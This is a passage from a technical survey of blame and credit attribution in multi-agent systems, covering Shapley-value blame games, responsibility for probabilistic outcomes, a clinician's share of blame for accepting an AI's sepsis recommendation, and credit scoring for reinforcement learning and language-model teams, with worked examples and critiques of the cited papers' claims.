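| At least 1 | 100% | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 125% | 33% |
| At least 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 13% |
| All 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 7% |

Marginal contribution satisfies performance monotonicity, but it assigns a total of four times the loss when any one agent could have prevented it, and nothing when the agents had to cooperate to prevent it. Average participation never assigns more than the loss, but it leaves most of the loss unassigned when several agents had to change to prevent it. It satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares only policies that leave the same agents pivotal. Both methods passed the gridworld test.

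The Banzhaf index and average participation, like the Shapley value, assign 5 each to the operator and the supervisor. Max-efficient rationality allows any split that sums to 10, including all 10 to either agent, so the auditor has to choose a tie-breaking rule.

Applying any of the rules requires the agents' policies, and a supervisor's policy is hard to learn from a record in which she rarely had anything to override. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose "Blackstone consistency", which requires that no agent receive more blame because its policy is uncertain. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. For the Shapley value, the analyst computes an agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and reports the lowest figure. In their experiments, using a single best estimate of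 the policies usually blamed an agent too much. Reporting the lowest figure never did, but the total blame assigned fell as the uncertainty grew. They warn that assigning less blame also weakens the incentive to behave well.

### Expected performance, single runs and duties

The blame game scores policies by their expected return, so it doesn't explain a recorded run. If the operator makes the harmful choice in one run out of ten and the supervisor never overrides, the expected loss is 1 and each gets a blame of 0.5. These values are the same whether an auditor is investigating a disaster or reviewing a run in which nothing went wrong.

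To adapt the game to one run, an auditor could replay that run with the inferred noise and give the coalition's members better policies. She should choose these policies for their expected return, before looking at the noise. If she chose them because they work in the replay, she would be exploiting luck that nobody could have known about and blaming a supervisor for failing to guess it. But when she chooses policies in advance, a coalition's value can be negative, because a sound decision sometimes turns out badly, and this makes cancellation possible again.

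The other difficulty is that agents may have no duty to follow the best available policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection while driving below the speed limit. The second driver ran a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the accident. The first would probably have avoided it by speeding. Judged only by outcomes, the first driver is more to blame, although the second broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues judge by outcomes because this gives practical guidance when the outcomes can be estimated, and they present it as a complement to judgements based on duties.

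The relay example from the earlier sections has the same problem. If the operator chooses 0 and the others pass it on faithfully, the operator could gain 20 by choosing 1. The relay could gain 10 by sending 1 anyway, and the executor could gain 10 by doing 1 anyway. The blame game assigns the operator 13.3 and the other two 3.3 each, so the relay takes blame for reporting accurately.

An auditor can correct this by comparing each agent with a prescribed policy instead of the optimal one. If the relay's duty is to pass on what it receives and the executor's is to follow it, both already comply, and the operator is assigned all 20. If drivers must obey the speed limit and the stop sign, neither driver's compliance would have prevented the collision, so nobody is assigned the loss. The stop-sign violation is a separate finding, which no division of the damage can express. A supervisor whose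 duty is to override harmful actions still gets 5, but would get nothing if its only duty were to keep a log. This method requires the duties to be written down already. Its marginal contributions can also be negative, because following a duty can make matters worse when others neglect theirs.

### Responsibility for a likely outcome

A more recent account asks whether the agents' strategies were enough to bring about a bad outcome. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, hold agent $i$ responsible for an outcome if there is a group $J$ without $i$ such that:

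- when only the members of $J$ keep their strategies, the outcome can still fail to occur;
- when $i$ keeps its strategy too, the outcome occurs in every possible history.

The supervisor meets this test. The operator's harmful choice alone does not guarantee the harm, since the supervisor could override it, but the choice and the supervisor's policy of never overriding together do. The operator is responsible by the same reasoning.

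The test is fragile when strategies involve chance. If the supervisor overrode at random one time in a hundred, some possible history would avoid the harm, and neither agent would count as responsible. Mu and Najib's numerical measure handles this better. They set the value of a coalition $A$ to the probability of the outcome $\varphi$ when its members keep their strategies and everyone else does as much as possible to prevent it:

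$$v(A) = \min_{\sigma_{-A}} P(\varphi \mid \sigma_A, \sigma_{-A}).$$

The Shapley value of this game is each agent's degree of responsibility. When the supervisor overrides at random, each agent's degree of responsibility is 0.495.

In the paper's own example, two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash unless at least one stops. Braking fails to stop the first vehicle 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. In the case examined, neither brakes.

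| Who keeps to not braking | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First vehicle only | 0.6 |
| Second vehicle only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first vehicle's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. They sum to 0.88 because there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash if both had braked. The first vehicle scores higher because its brakes would have been more likely to work. These scores are a sensible measure of what each vehicle could have done at the junction, but poor grip would lower the second vehicle's score even if the cause was worn tyres that its owner should have replaced.

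The 2021 game produces the same numbers if the return is the probability of avoiding a crash. The first vehicle could have gained 0.8 by braking, the second 0.4, and both together 0.88, so their Shapley values are again 0.64 and 0.24. The two games always agree as long as they allow the same strategies. In the 2021 game, a coalition changes its strategy while the other agents keep theirs. The 2026 game reverses these roles, which makes no difference because the Shapley value averages over all orders of arrival.

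The newer measure therefore also violates performance monotonicity. If the returns of 0, 0.9 and 2 in the counterexample become success probabilities of 0, 0.45 and 1, agent 1's switch lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.55 but raises the agent's degree of responsibility from 0.5 to 0.55. Like the 2021 game, the measure evaluates strategies, even though Mu and Najib call it retrospective.

Neither account has a separate category for omissions. Not braking is treated as a strategy like any other, and failing to override counts exactly as much as causing the harm. Mu and Najib mention an earlier framework, which they developed with a colleague, that distinguishes active from passive responsibility, but they note that it doesn't use counterfactual reasoning or guarantee a fair division. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it has to add that judgement after computing the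 scores.

### The clinician's 73.5%

The sepsis clinician was also a supervisor who failed to override the AI. In their paper on effect decomposition, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that she should bear 73.5% of the blame for accepting the AI's recommendation at step 10. They add her own 19.1% of the effect to the 54.4% that runs through the patient's condition. They exclude the AI's 26.5% because she may not have been able to predict how an unfamiliar version of the model would respond.

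The argument needs an account of what she knew, and they refer to earlier work on blame for one. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, build on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that measures blame relative to an "epistemic state", a probability distribution over the ways the world might work. Let $\delta$ be how much more likely the bad outcome was, according to that state, under the chosen action $a$ than under an alternative $a'$, or zero if it was no more likely. With $c$ for the expected cost of an action and $N$ for a number larger than any of these costs, the degree of blame relative to $a'$ is

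$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest value found for any alternative action. That value is lower for alternatives that would have required more effort, time or danger, so someone who could have prevented an outcome only by giving up her life receives little or no blame.

As an illustration, suppose a competent clinician at step 10 would have expected treatment to fail with 70% probability under ventilation and 40% under vasopressors. Then $\delta$ is 0.3. If $N$ is 10 and vasopressors carry an extra cost of 2, the actual clinician's degree of blame is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. This calculation does not use the effect of 0.82, which is conditional on the whole recorded run, including how the patient reacted after step 10. She could not have known that when she decided. Subtracting the AI's share from the effect removes one thing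 she couldn't foresee, but the result still depends on chance events in the patient's later course.

Subtracting an agent's Shapley share also poorly represents ignorance of how that agent would react. Suppose the operator in the relay example couldn't foresee what the relay and the executor would do. Subtracting the executor's share of 10 from the total of 20 leaves 10, or 50%. But an operator who expected both to repeat their recorded actions would have predicted an improvement of only 4, or 20%. The other 6 is the interaction, which requires the executor's response but counts towards the states' part. The clinician's 54.4% may contain a similar interaction. Her own 19.1% has the same weakness, because some of her later decisions would have been reactions to AI recommendations that she supposedly couldn't predict.

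The clinician may be at fault for not knowing what the AI would do. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely believes he can drive safely. We still blame him, because we judge him by the beliefs he should have had. If the hospital had offered her training on the new model and she had skipped it, an auditor could reasonably restore some of the 26.5%. If nobody had told her that the model had changed, some of the blame might belong to whoever introduced it.

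A stricter condition, from Naumov's (2018) *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, would excuse her altogether. Under it, an agent with incomplete information is to blame only if it knew it had a strategy to prevent the outcome and knew which strategy that was. Read literally, this excuses anyone whose best option might still have failed, and the vasopressors had an estimated 18% chance of failing. A graded measure such as Friedenberg and Halpern's suits medicine better.

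Friedenberg and Halpern's treatment of groups includes the cost of coordination, which the 2021 blame game leaves out. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman expects many others to overfish and correctly believes that his own restraint would change nothing, so his individual blame is close to zero. The group could still have saved the fish by coordinating, for instance by installing sensors or lobbying for catch limits. Friedenberg and Halpern multiply the improvement the group could have made by a factor that falls as the cost of coordination rises, then divide the result with the Shapley value. If coordination would certainly have saved the fish and its cost reduces the factor to 0.8, each of the 100 identical fishermen gets a blame of 0.008. If they share no language and can hardly coordinate, each gets almost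 no blame. The 2021 game would assign each fisherman a hundredth of the loss in both cases, because it assumes that coalitions can coordinate at no cost.

The cost of coordination could matter a great deal for a clinician and an AI that she can't question. But Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action and leave sequences of decisions to later work, so their definition doesn't cover a treatment that lasts 20 rounds.

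The 73.5% also leaves out the AI's recommendation at step 10. The decomposition covers the clinician's acceptance and takes the recommendation as given, but the AI could have recommended antibiotics and vasopressors. If the clinician had accepted that recommendation, the patient would have received the same treatment as after an override. Either of them could therefore have produced the 0.82, and applying the blame game to this one decision gives each of them half.

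Whether the AI deserves its half depends on which probabilities the auditor uses to judge its choice. Ventilation may have been the right choice under the altered probabilities from which the AI learned, but it was probably a mistake under the simulator's true ones. Much of the responsibility for that mistake would lie with the people who trained the AI, who are not players in the game.

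## Scoring single actions and using scores as rewards

Training an agent requires deciding after every run which of its actions to encourage. A run may contain a hundred actions and end in a single reward, and dividing that reward among the actions is called the credit assignment problem. The Shapley value can divide the reward if the players are single actions instead of agents. Li and colleagues use it this way in their paper on training agents, mentioned earlier for its independent-noise assumption. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) had developed the underlying scores to explain why an outcome occurred.

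### A game between actions

Every action in the recorded run is a player. To evaluate a coalition $Z$, the analyst replaces its actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy and replays the run. The coalition's worth is what the replacement costs:

$$f(Z) = Y - \mathbb{E}[Y_Z \mid \tau].$$

The action at each step of the replay depends on whether it belongs to the coalition and whether the state still matches the record:

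| | State matches the record | State differs |
|---|---|---|
| In the coalition | Drawn from the baseline policy | Drawn from the baseline policy |
| Outside the coalition | Recorded action | Drawn from the agent's usual policy |

Actions outside the coalition can therefore respond to changes, so an action that works only through later ones gets credit. In one run of the relay example, the operator chose 1 and the outcome was 20. The baseline is 0 for everyone. Replacing the relay's signal makes the executor do 0 as well, which lowers the outcome by 16. Replacing the executor's action, or both, also lowers it by 16. Replacing the operator's choice lowers it by the full 20, whatever else is replaced. The Shapley value gives the operator 9.33 and the other two 5.33 each.

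During training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own current policy as the baseline. The score then measures whether this particular action was better than what the agent usually does. Suppose the operator picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and the others always copy. A fresh draw from the relay's policy gives the signal it already sent, so the relay loses its credit:

| Baseline | Operator | Relay | Executor | Sum |
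|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 9.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 20 |
| Each one's own policy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The sums differ because the scores divide the gap between the recorded outcome and what the baseline would have achieved.

Li and colleagues show the same dependence in DoorKey, a small grid puzzle where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They scored each step of a perfect 13-step run against two baselines. When the baseline was random moves, every step got a similar score because a single wrong step could ruin the run, though the scores tapered off once the door was open. When the baseline instead walked the shortest path to the goal and ignored walls, the steps after the door scored about zero, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room shared the credit equally. Neither set of scores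 is more correct, so anyone who publishes such scores should name the baseline.

### Does every cause get credit?

Li and colleagues set four conditions for causal credit. Their formal versions start from a simple comparison. Fix the noise $\mathbf{u}$, change some of the other actions to alternatives $\mathbf{z}'$ (or leave them all alone), and see what happens when action $X$ also changes to $x'$:

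$$c = Y_{\mathbf{z}'}(\mathbf{u}) - Y_{\mathbf{z}',x'}(\mathbf{u}).$$

- Causal admissibility: if $c$ is zero for all noise values and all alternatives, the action's score is zero.
- Causal power: if $c$ is nonzero for any noise values and alternatives, the score is not zero.
- Causal normality: if an action has the same effects in two systems, it gets more credit in the one where the alternatives it improves on are more probable.
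- Causal effect scaling: if the alternatives are equally probable in two systems, the action gets more credit in the one where its effects are larger.

The paper claims that its scores meet all four, but they don't meet causal power. The relay in the last table is one counterexample, since sending 0 would have lost 16 and its score is zero. The two doctors from the section on zero scores are another, and they avoid the objection that the relay would never have sent 0. One dose saves the patient, and two are as deadly as none. Both doctors withheld the drug, as their policy prescribes, and the baseline is to give it. Replacing either action alone saves the patient, so $f = 0 - 1 = -1$, while replacing both gives $f = 0$. Each action contributes −1 when it joins first and +1 when it joins second, so both score zero even though $c$ is −1 for each.

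Even a single action can violate the condition. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability among three doses, which lead to outcomes of 0, 5 and 10. Its policy's average outcome is 5, so choosing the middle dose scores zero, although either alternative would have changed the outcome by 5.

The appendix's proof that the Shapley average is nonzero relies on the fact that some marginal contribution must be nonzero and has a positive weight, but other contributions could cancel it. In training, the middle dose's score of zero is harmless, because an action exactly as good as the agent's average needs neither encouragement nor discouragement. But the zero would mislead a reader who wants to know why the run ended as it did.

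Causal admissibility also has a weakness, which comes from the independent-noise assumption. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at random, and a fair coin toss then decides whether it gets a reward of 1, whichever button it pressed. If the agent wins the toss, the replay reuses that toss when it draws the same button and tosses again when it draws the other. The expected reward is 0.75, so the press gets a credit of 0.25 even though it could not influence the coin. After a losing toss, the credit would be −0.25. Li and colleagues present zero credit for such an action as a strength of their method, but under their replay rule the credit is zero only on average over many runs. Under noise monotonicity, the toss would come out the same for both buttons, so the credit would be zero every time.

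### Does training still find the best policy?

Li and colleagues claim that training on these scores instead of the original rewards does not change the policy an algorithm ends up with. Part of this claim is easy to verify. The scores in a run sum to the outcome minus what the baseline would have achieved. With a fixed baseline, the expected total is the policy's expected outcome minus a constant, so the same policy maximises both. The baseline has to stay fixed during each update, because if it changed along with the policy, the expected total would be zero for every policy.

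They also make a stronger claim about policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of each action in proportion to some score. According to their lemma, weighting each action by its own credit $\phi_t$ gives the same average update as weighting every action by the whole outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \phi_t \nabla \log \pi(X_t \mid S_t)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[Y \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(X_t \mid S_t)\Bigr].$$

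The proof shows only that the total credit can replace $Y$. It doesn't justify multiplying each action by its own credit alone, as the left-hand side does, and this can change the update. Suppose an agent succeeds at a two-step task if both of its choices are right, and each is right half the time. Making the second choice slightly more reliable after a correct first one raises the success rate by 0.5 per unit of probability. The second action's own credit gives an update of only 0.375, because the rest of its effect is credited to the first action.

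The update still points in the right direction here, so an agent with separate parameters for each state would learn the same behaviour, but more slowly. A neural network shares parameters across many states, so scaling some updates down more than others could change the policy it converges to. The claim that any policy-gradient algorithm will reach the same optimum therefore needs another proof or evidence from larger systems.

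### One coalition at a time

With 100 actions there are $2^{100}$ coalitions, so exact scores are out of the question. Li and colleagues sample coalitions instead and use each replay to update all the scores at once. Let $T$ be the number of actions and $k$ the size of the sampled coalition. An action's weight is

$$\kappa_t = \frac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{k-1}} \ \text{inside the coalition}, \qquad \kappa_t = -\frac{1}{T\binom{T-1}{k}} \ \text{outside it}.$$

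The estimate is the average, over the samples, of $\kappa_t f(Z)$ divided by the probability of drawing $Z$. Very small and very large coalitions have the largest weights, so the algorithm draws them most often. It can shorten replays by substituting a learned estimate for the later rewards, which reduces random error but adds a bias proportional to the learned estimate's largest error.

In most of their training, they draw only one coalition per run. All actions inside it share one score, and those outside share another, with the opposite sign and usually a different size. An irrelevant action's score averages to zero only over many samples, so the scores from one run are no use as an explanation. For the DoorKey scores, they drew 4,096 coalitions. Learning can still work despite this noise because the algorithm averages over thousands of runs.

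They built the scores into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and added a memory that replays runs containing high-scoring actions more often. Their SkillLuck test has 100 steps, and the first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, and on the luck branch a coin toss does. After discounting, the skill branch is worth about 0.91 if the agent plays it correctly, and the luck branch about 0.45. Without further noise, several of the ten existing methods matched or beat the new one. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over a whole run, this adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 29, about 60 times the difference between the branches. The new method then had the highest success rate over 50 runs, while ordinary PPO and REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, both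 failed. The new method works despite the noise because a replay reuses the recorded noise, which then cancels out of $f(Z)$.

In a related test, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, raising its mean from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The new method learned the right action in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. Each training run took twice as many simulated steps as PPO's, but the method needed only a quarter as many runs.

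The Combinatorial Lock tests delayed rewards. The agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row to earn a reward of 1, and at each step it can take a shortcut worth about half as much. Random play would complete the longest lock about once in 33 million attempts, so every method started with one successful run in its memory. Every existing method had collapsed at 15 steps, while the new one kept working, although it got worse on the longest chains. It needed both the Shapley scores and the replay memory. Sampling 16 coalitions per run made each run take 17 times as much simulation, and Li and colleagues concede that their method did not outperform the others when compared by total simulation.

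These results are good evidence that the method works on small problems where most of the reward is noise or arrives late. All the training tests used tiny environments built to isolate those difficulties, and the method needs a simulator that can restart from any recorded state. Li and colleagues leave larger benchmarks such as Atari games to future work.

### Crediting teams of language models

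In 2018, Foerster and colleagues trained teams of agents with counterfactual baselines. In this method, a central critic estimates how much an agent's action added compared with its alternatives, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Because it changes one agent's action at a time, it gives neither of two agents credit when either could have done the job alone. In 2021, Jiahui Li and colleagues proposed Shapley counterfactual credits, which brought the Shapley average into multi-agent learning.

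In teams of language models, the outcome is usually a text that the last agent writes. The fixed-action game would give that agent all the credit, since the others affect the outcome only through what it writes. A game in which the agents react would share the credit, but requires rerunning the models. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that each rerun takes many model calls and can change everything written afterward. They add that removing a set of agents is not a well-defined change if the result depends on the order of the messages.

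Their alternative analyses only the recorded run. A language model reads the transcript and starts from the points in the final answer that earned marks under a scoring rubric. It traces each point back to the statements that supported it and notes which agent produced, combined or passed on each statement. The result is a list of the smallest groups of agents sufficient to support the point. If $f_o(C)$ is 1 when coalition $C$ contains such a group for point $o$, and $\omega_o$ is the number of marks, then

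$$v(C) = \sum_o \omega_o f_o(C),$$

and the Shapley value divides this total.

In one example, agent B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer directly from B's version. B and E suffice, so each gets half the marks and C gets nothing. If E had seen only C's version, all three would have been necessary and each would have got a third. The method therefore credits intermediaries, but each agent's share shrinks as the chain gets longer, as in the response game.

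Jiang and colleagues tested it on 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate subproblems. They compared its scores with exact Shapley values from rerunning every coalition:

| Method | Rank correlation with exact scores | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing one run | 0.81 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.58 | 15.1 | 54.8 |
| Asking a model to judge contributions directly | 0.48 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
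| Rerunning every coalition | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |

The 85.7% saving over exact scoring comes from skipping six of the seven coalitions that three agents can form. The accuracy is more informative, but the test was favourable because the agents did not interact and the main analysis excluded rubric items on which the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. One recurring error was identifying only one agent when either of two would have been enough.

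Four more complex workflows had no correct scores for comparison, so the researchers planted false statements in each agent's output and measured how much the result worsened. The average rank correlation between this decline and the traced scores was 0.61 for mild errors and 0.87 for moderate and severe ones. Some agents with low scores could still ruin the result when corrupted, because they controlled a critical step. An auditor who relies on contribution scores alone could therefore miss weak points.

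The method depends on the language model's reading of the transcript. Jiang and colleagues checked this reading by deleting the statements that supposedly supported a point and having the same agent write its message again, which confirmed 149 of 160 links. This is good evidence that the reported links are real, but it doesn't show how many the method misses, and it requires a small version of the reruns they want to avoid. When they changed the model that read the transcript, the agents' rankings stayed similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, but the links often differed, and with one replacement only about 6% matched. I'd trust the order of the scores more than their size. The method also can't find the kind of omission discussed in the previous section, because an agent that should have objected but stayed silent leaves nothing to trace.

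### From agent credit to message rewards

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a proposal without experiments, uses reruns to compute Shapley scores and turns them into training signals for individual messages. If a run succeeds, a judge labels each of an agent's messages +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it furthers or works against that agent's overall contribution. For an agent with score $\phi$ and $k$ messages, the reward for a message with label $s$ is

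$$r = \phi\left(\frac{1}{k} + \lambda(s - \bar{s})\right),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the agent's average label and $\lambda$ controls how much the labels matter. With $\phi = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.3$ and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, the rewards are 0.38, 0.20 and 0.02. They always sum to $\phi$, so a wrong label only moves credit between one agent's own messages.

The agents' scores sum to the system's full reward, as claimed in the proposal, only if the baseline team gets zero reward. If weaker models replaced all the agents and still got a reward of 0.5 on a task where the real team got 0.85, the agents' scores would sum to only 0.35.

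A failed run has a reward of zero, so dividing the reward gives the agents little information. The proposal instead uses a binary search to find the first message after which a judge considers the run off track. It then trains the agent to prefer a better message at that point, and judges later attempts at repair separately. But a binary search needs the judge's verdict to change only once, and a successful repair would change it back. If the run went wrong, recovered and went wrong again, the search might return the second error instead of the first. Checking every message in order would avoid this but require more calls to the judge.

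According to the proposal, Shapley rewards also discourage duplicated work, because a duplicate adds almost nothing. This is true of an agent that only copies, since it has nothing to copy when the original author is removed. But an agent that independently redoes a colleague's work could replace that colleague, so by symmetry each gets half the credit for it. If agents learn from their own scores, redoing finished work can therefore earn a higher reward than doing something small but useful.

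### Fair credit can reward the worse choice

Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this kind of conflict between fair credit and good incentives is hard to avoid. A creator, such as a programmer, can produce a result in several ways, some of which rely on other people's earlier work. Let $v(S, x)$ be the value that the group $S$ contributes if she chooses option $x$. It is never negative and never falls when someone joins. A credit rule gives each person a nonnegative share, which may depend on the options she didn't choose. They consider three fairness conditions:

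- Efficiency: the shares sum to the full value of the chosen option.
- Nullity: someone who adds nothing under any option gets nothing.
- Submodularity: for any two value functions $v$ and $w$, the credit for their pointwise maximum plus the credit for their pointwise minimum is at most the credit for $v$ plus the credit for $w$.

Submodularity means overlapping contributions don't generate extra credit, and it is weaker than the additivity Shapley assumed. The theorem is that no rule with all three properties always leads the creator to the option with the highest total value, even if she can contribute something herself.

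In their example, one option is worth 0.01, all of it due to the creator, and the other is worth 1, all of it due to the author of an earlier work.

| Option chosen | Total value | Creator's credit | Earlier author's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own poor solution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Building on the earlier work | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She maximises her credit by choosing the poor solution, which loses 99% of the possible value. The 0.01 could be any positive number, so the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%. If both options were worth 1, she would still prefer her own, like a programmer who rewrites a good library to avoid sharing the credit.

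The three conditions prevent a rule from fixing this by giving her credit for the option she passed up. We can split $v$ into two parts, the values for the chosen option and the values for all the others. The second part is worth nothing under the chosen option, so efficiency and nonnegative shares give everyone zero for it. The two parts never overlap, so their maximum is $v$ and their minimum is zero. By submodularity, nobody's credit under $v$ can exceed their credit under the first part. Both sets of shares sum to the same total, so they are identical, and the unchosen options don't affect anyone's share. If the creator contributed nothing to the chosen option, nullity then gives her no credit.

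Without the submodularity requirement, one rule that works is to give everyone who could contribute under some option an equal share of whatever value results. In the example, the creator gets 0.005 from the poor solution and 0.5 from the good one, so she chooses the good one. However, the rule ignores how much each person contributed, so it gives the earlier author half the credit for a solution that didn't use their work.

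The theorem applies to credit rules for a fixed game. Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that it does not rule out using counterfactuals to define the game, as Li and colleagues do. Suppose the creator in the example built on the earlier work, and the baseline is that she chooses the poor solution and the earlier work doesn't exist. Under Li and colleagues' coalition rule, replacing her choice lowers the result's value by 0.99, removing the earlier work lowers it by 1, and doing both lowers it by 0.99. She scores 0.49 and the earlier author scores 0.50. She would have scored zero if she had chosen the poor solution, so she now prefers the better one. The scores sum to 0.99 instead of 1 because they divide the improvement over the baseline, not the value of the result.

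This repair does not always work. If she also had a third option, worth 0.6, that she could produce alone, it would earn her 0.59, so she would choose it over the option worth 1. Li and colleagues avoid the problem because a single learner takes all the actions and receives the sum of the scores. When separate agents each keep their own share, the choice that maximises an agent's share can differ from the one that maximises the total.
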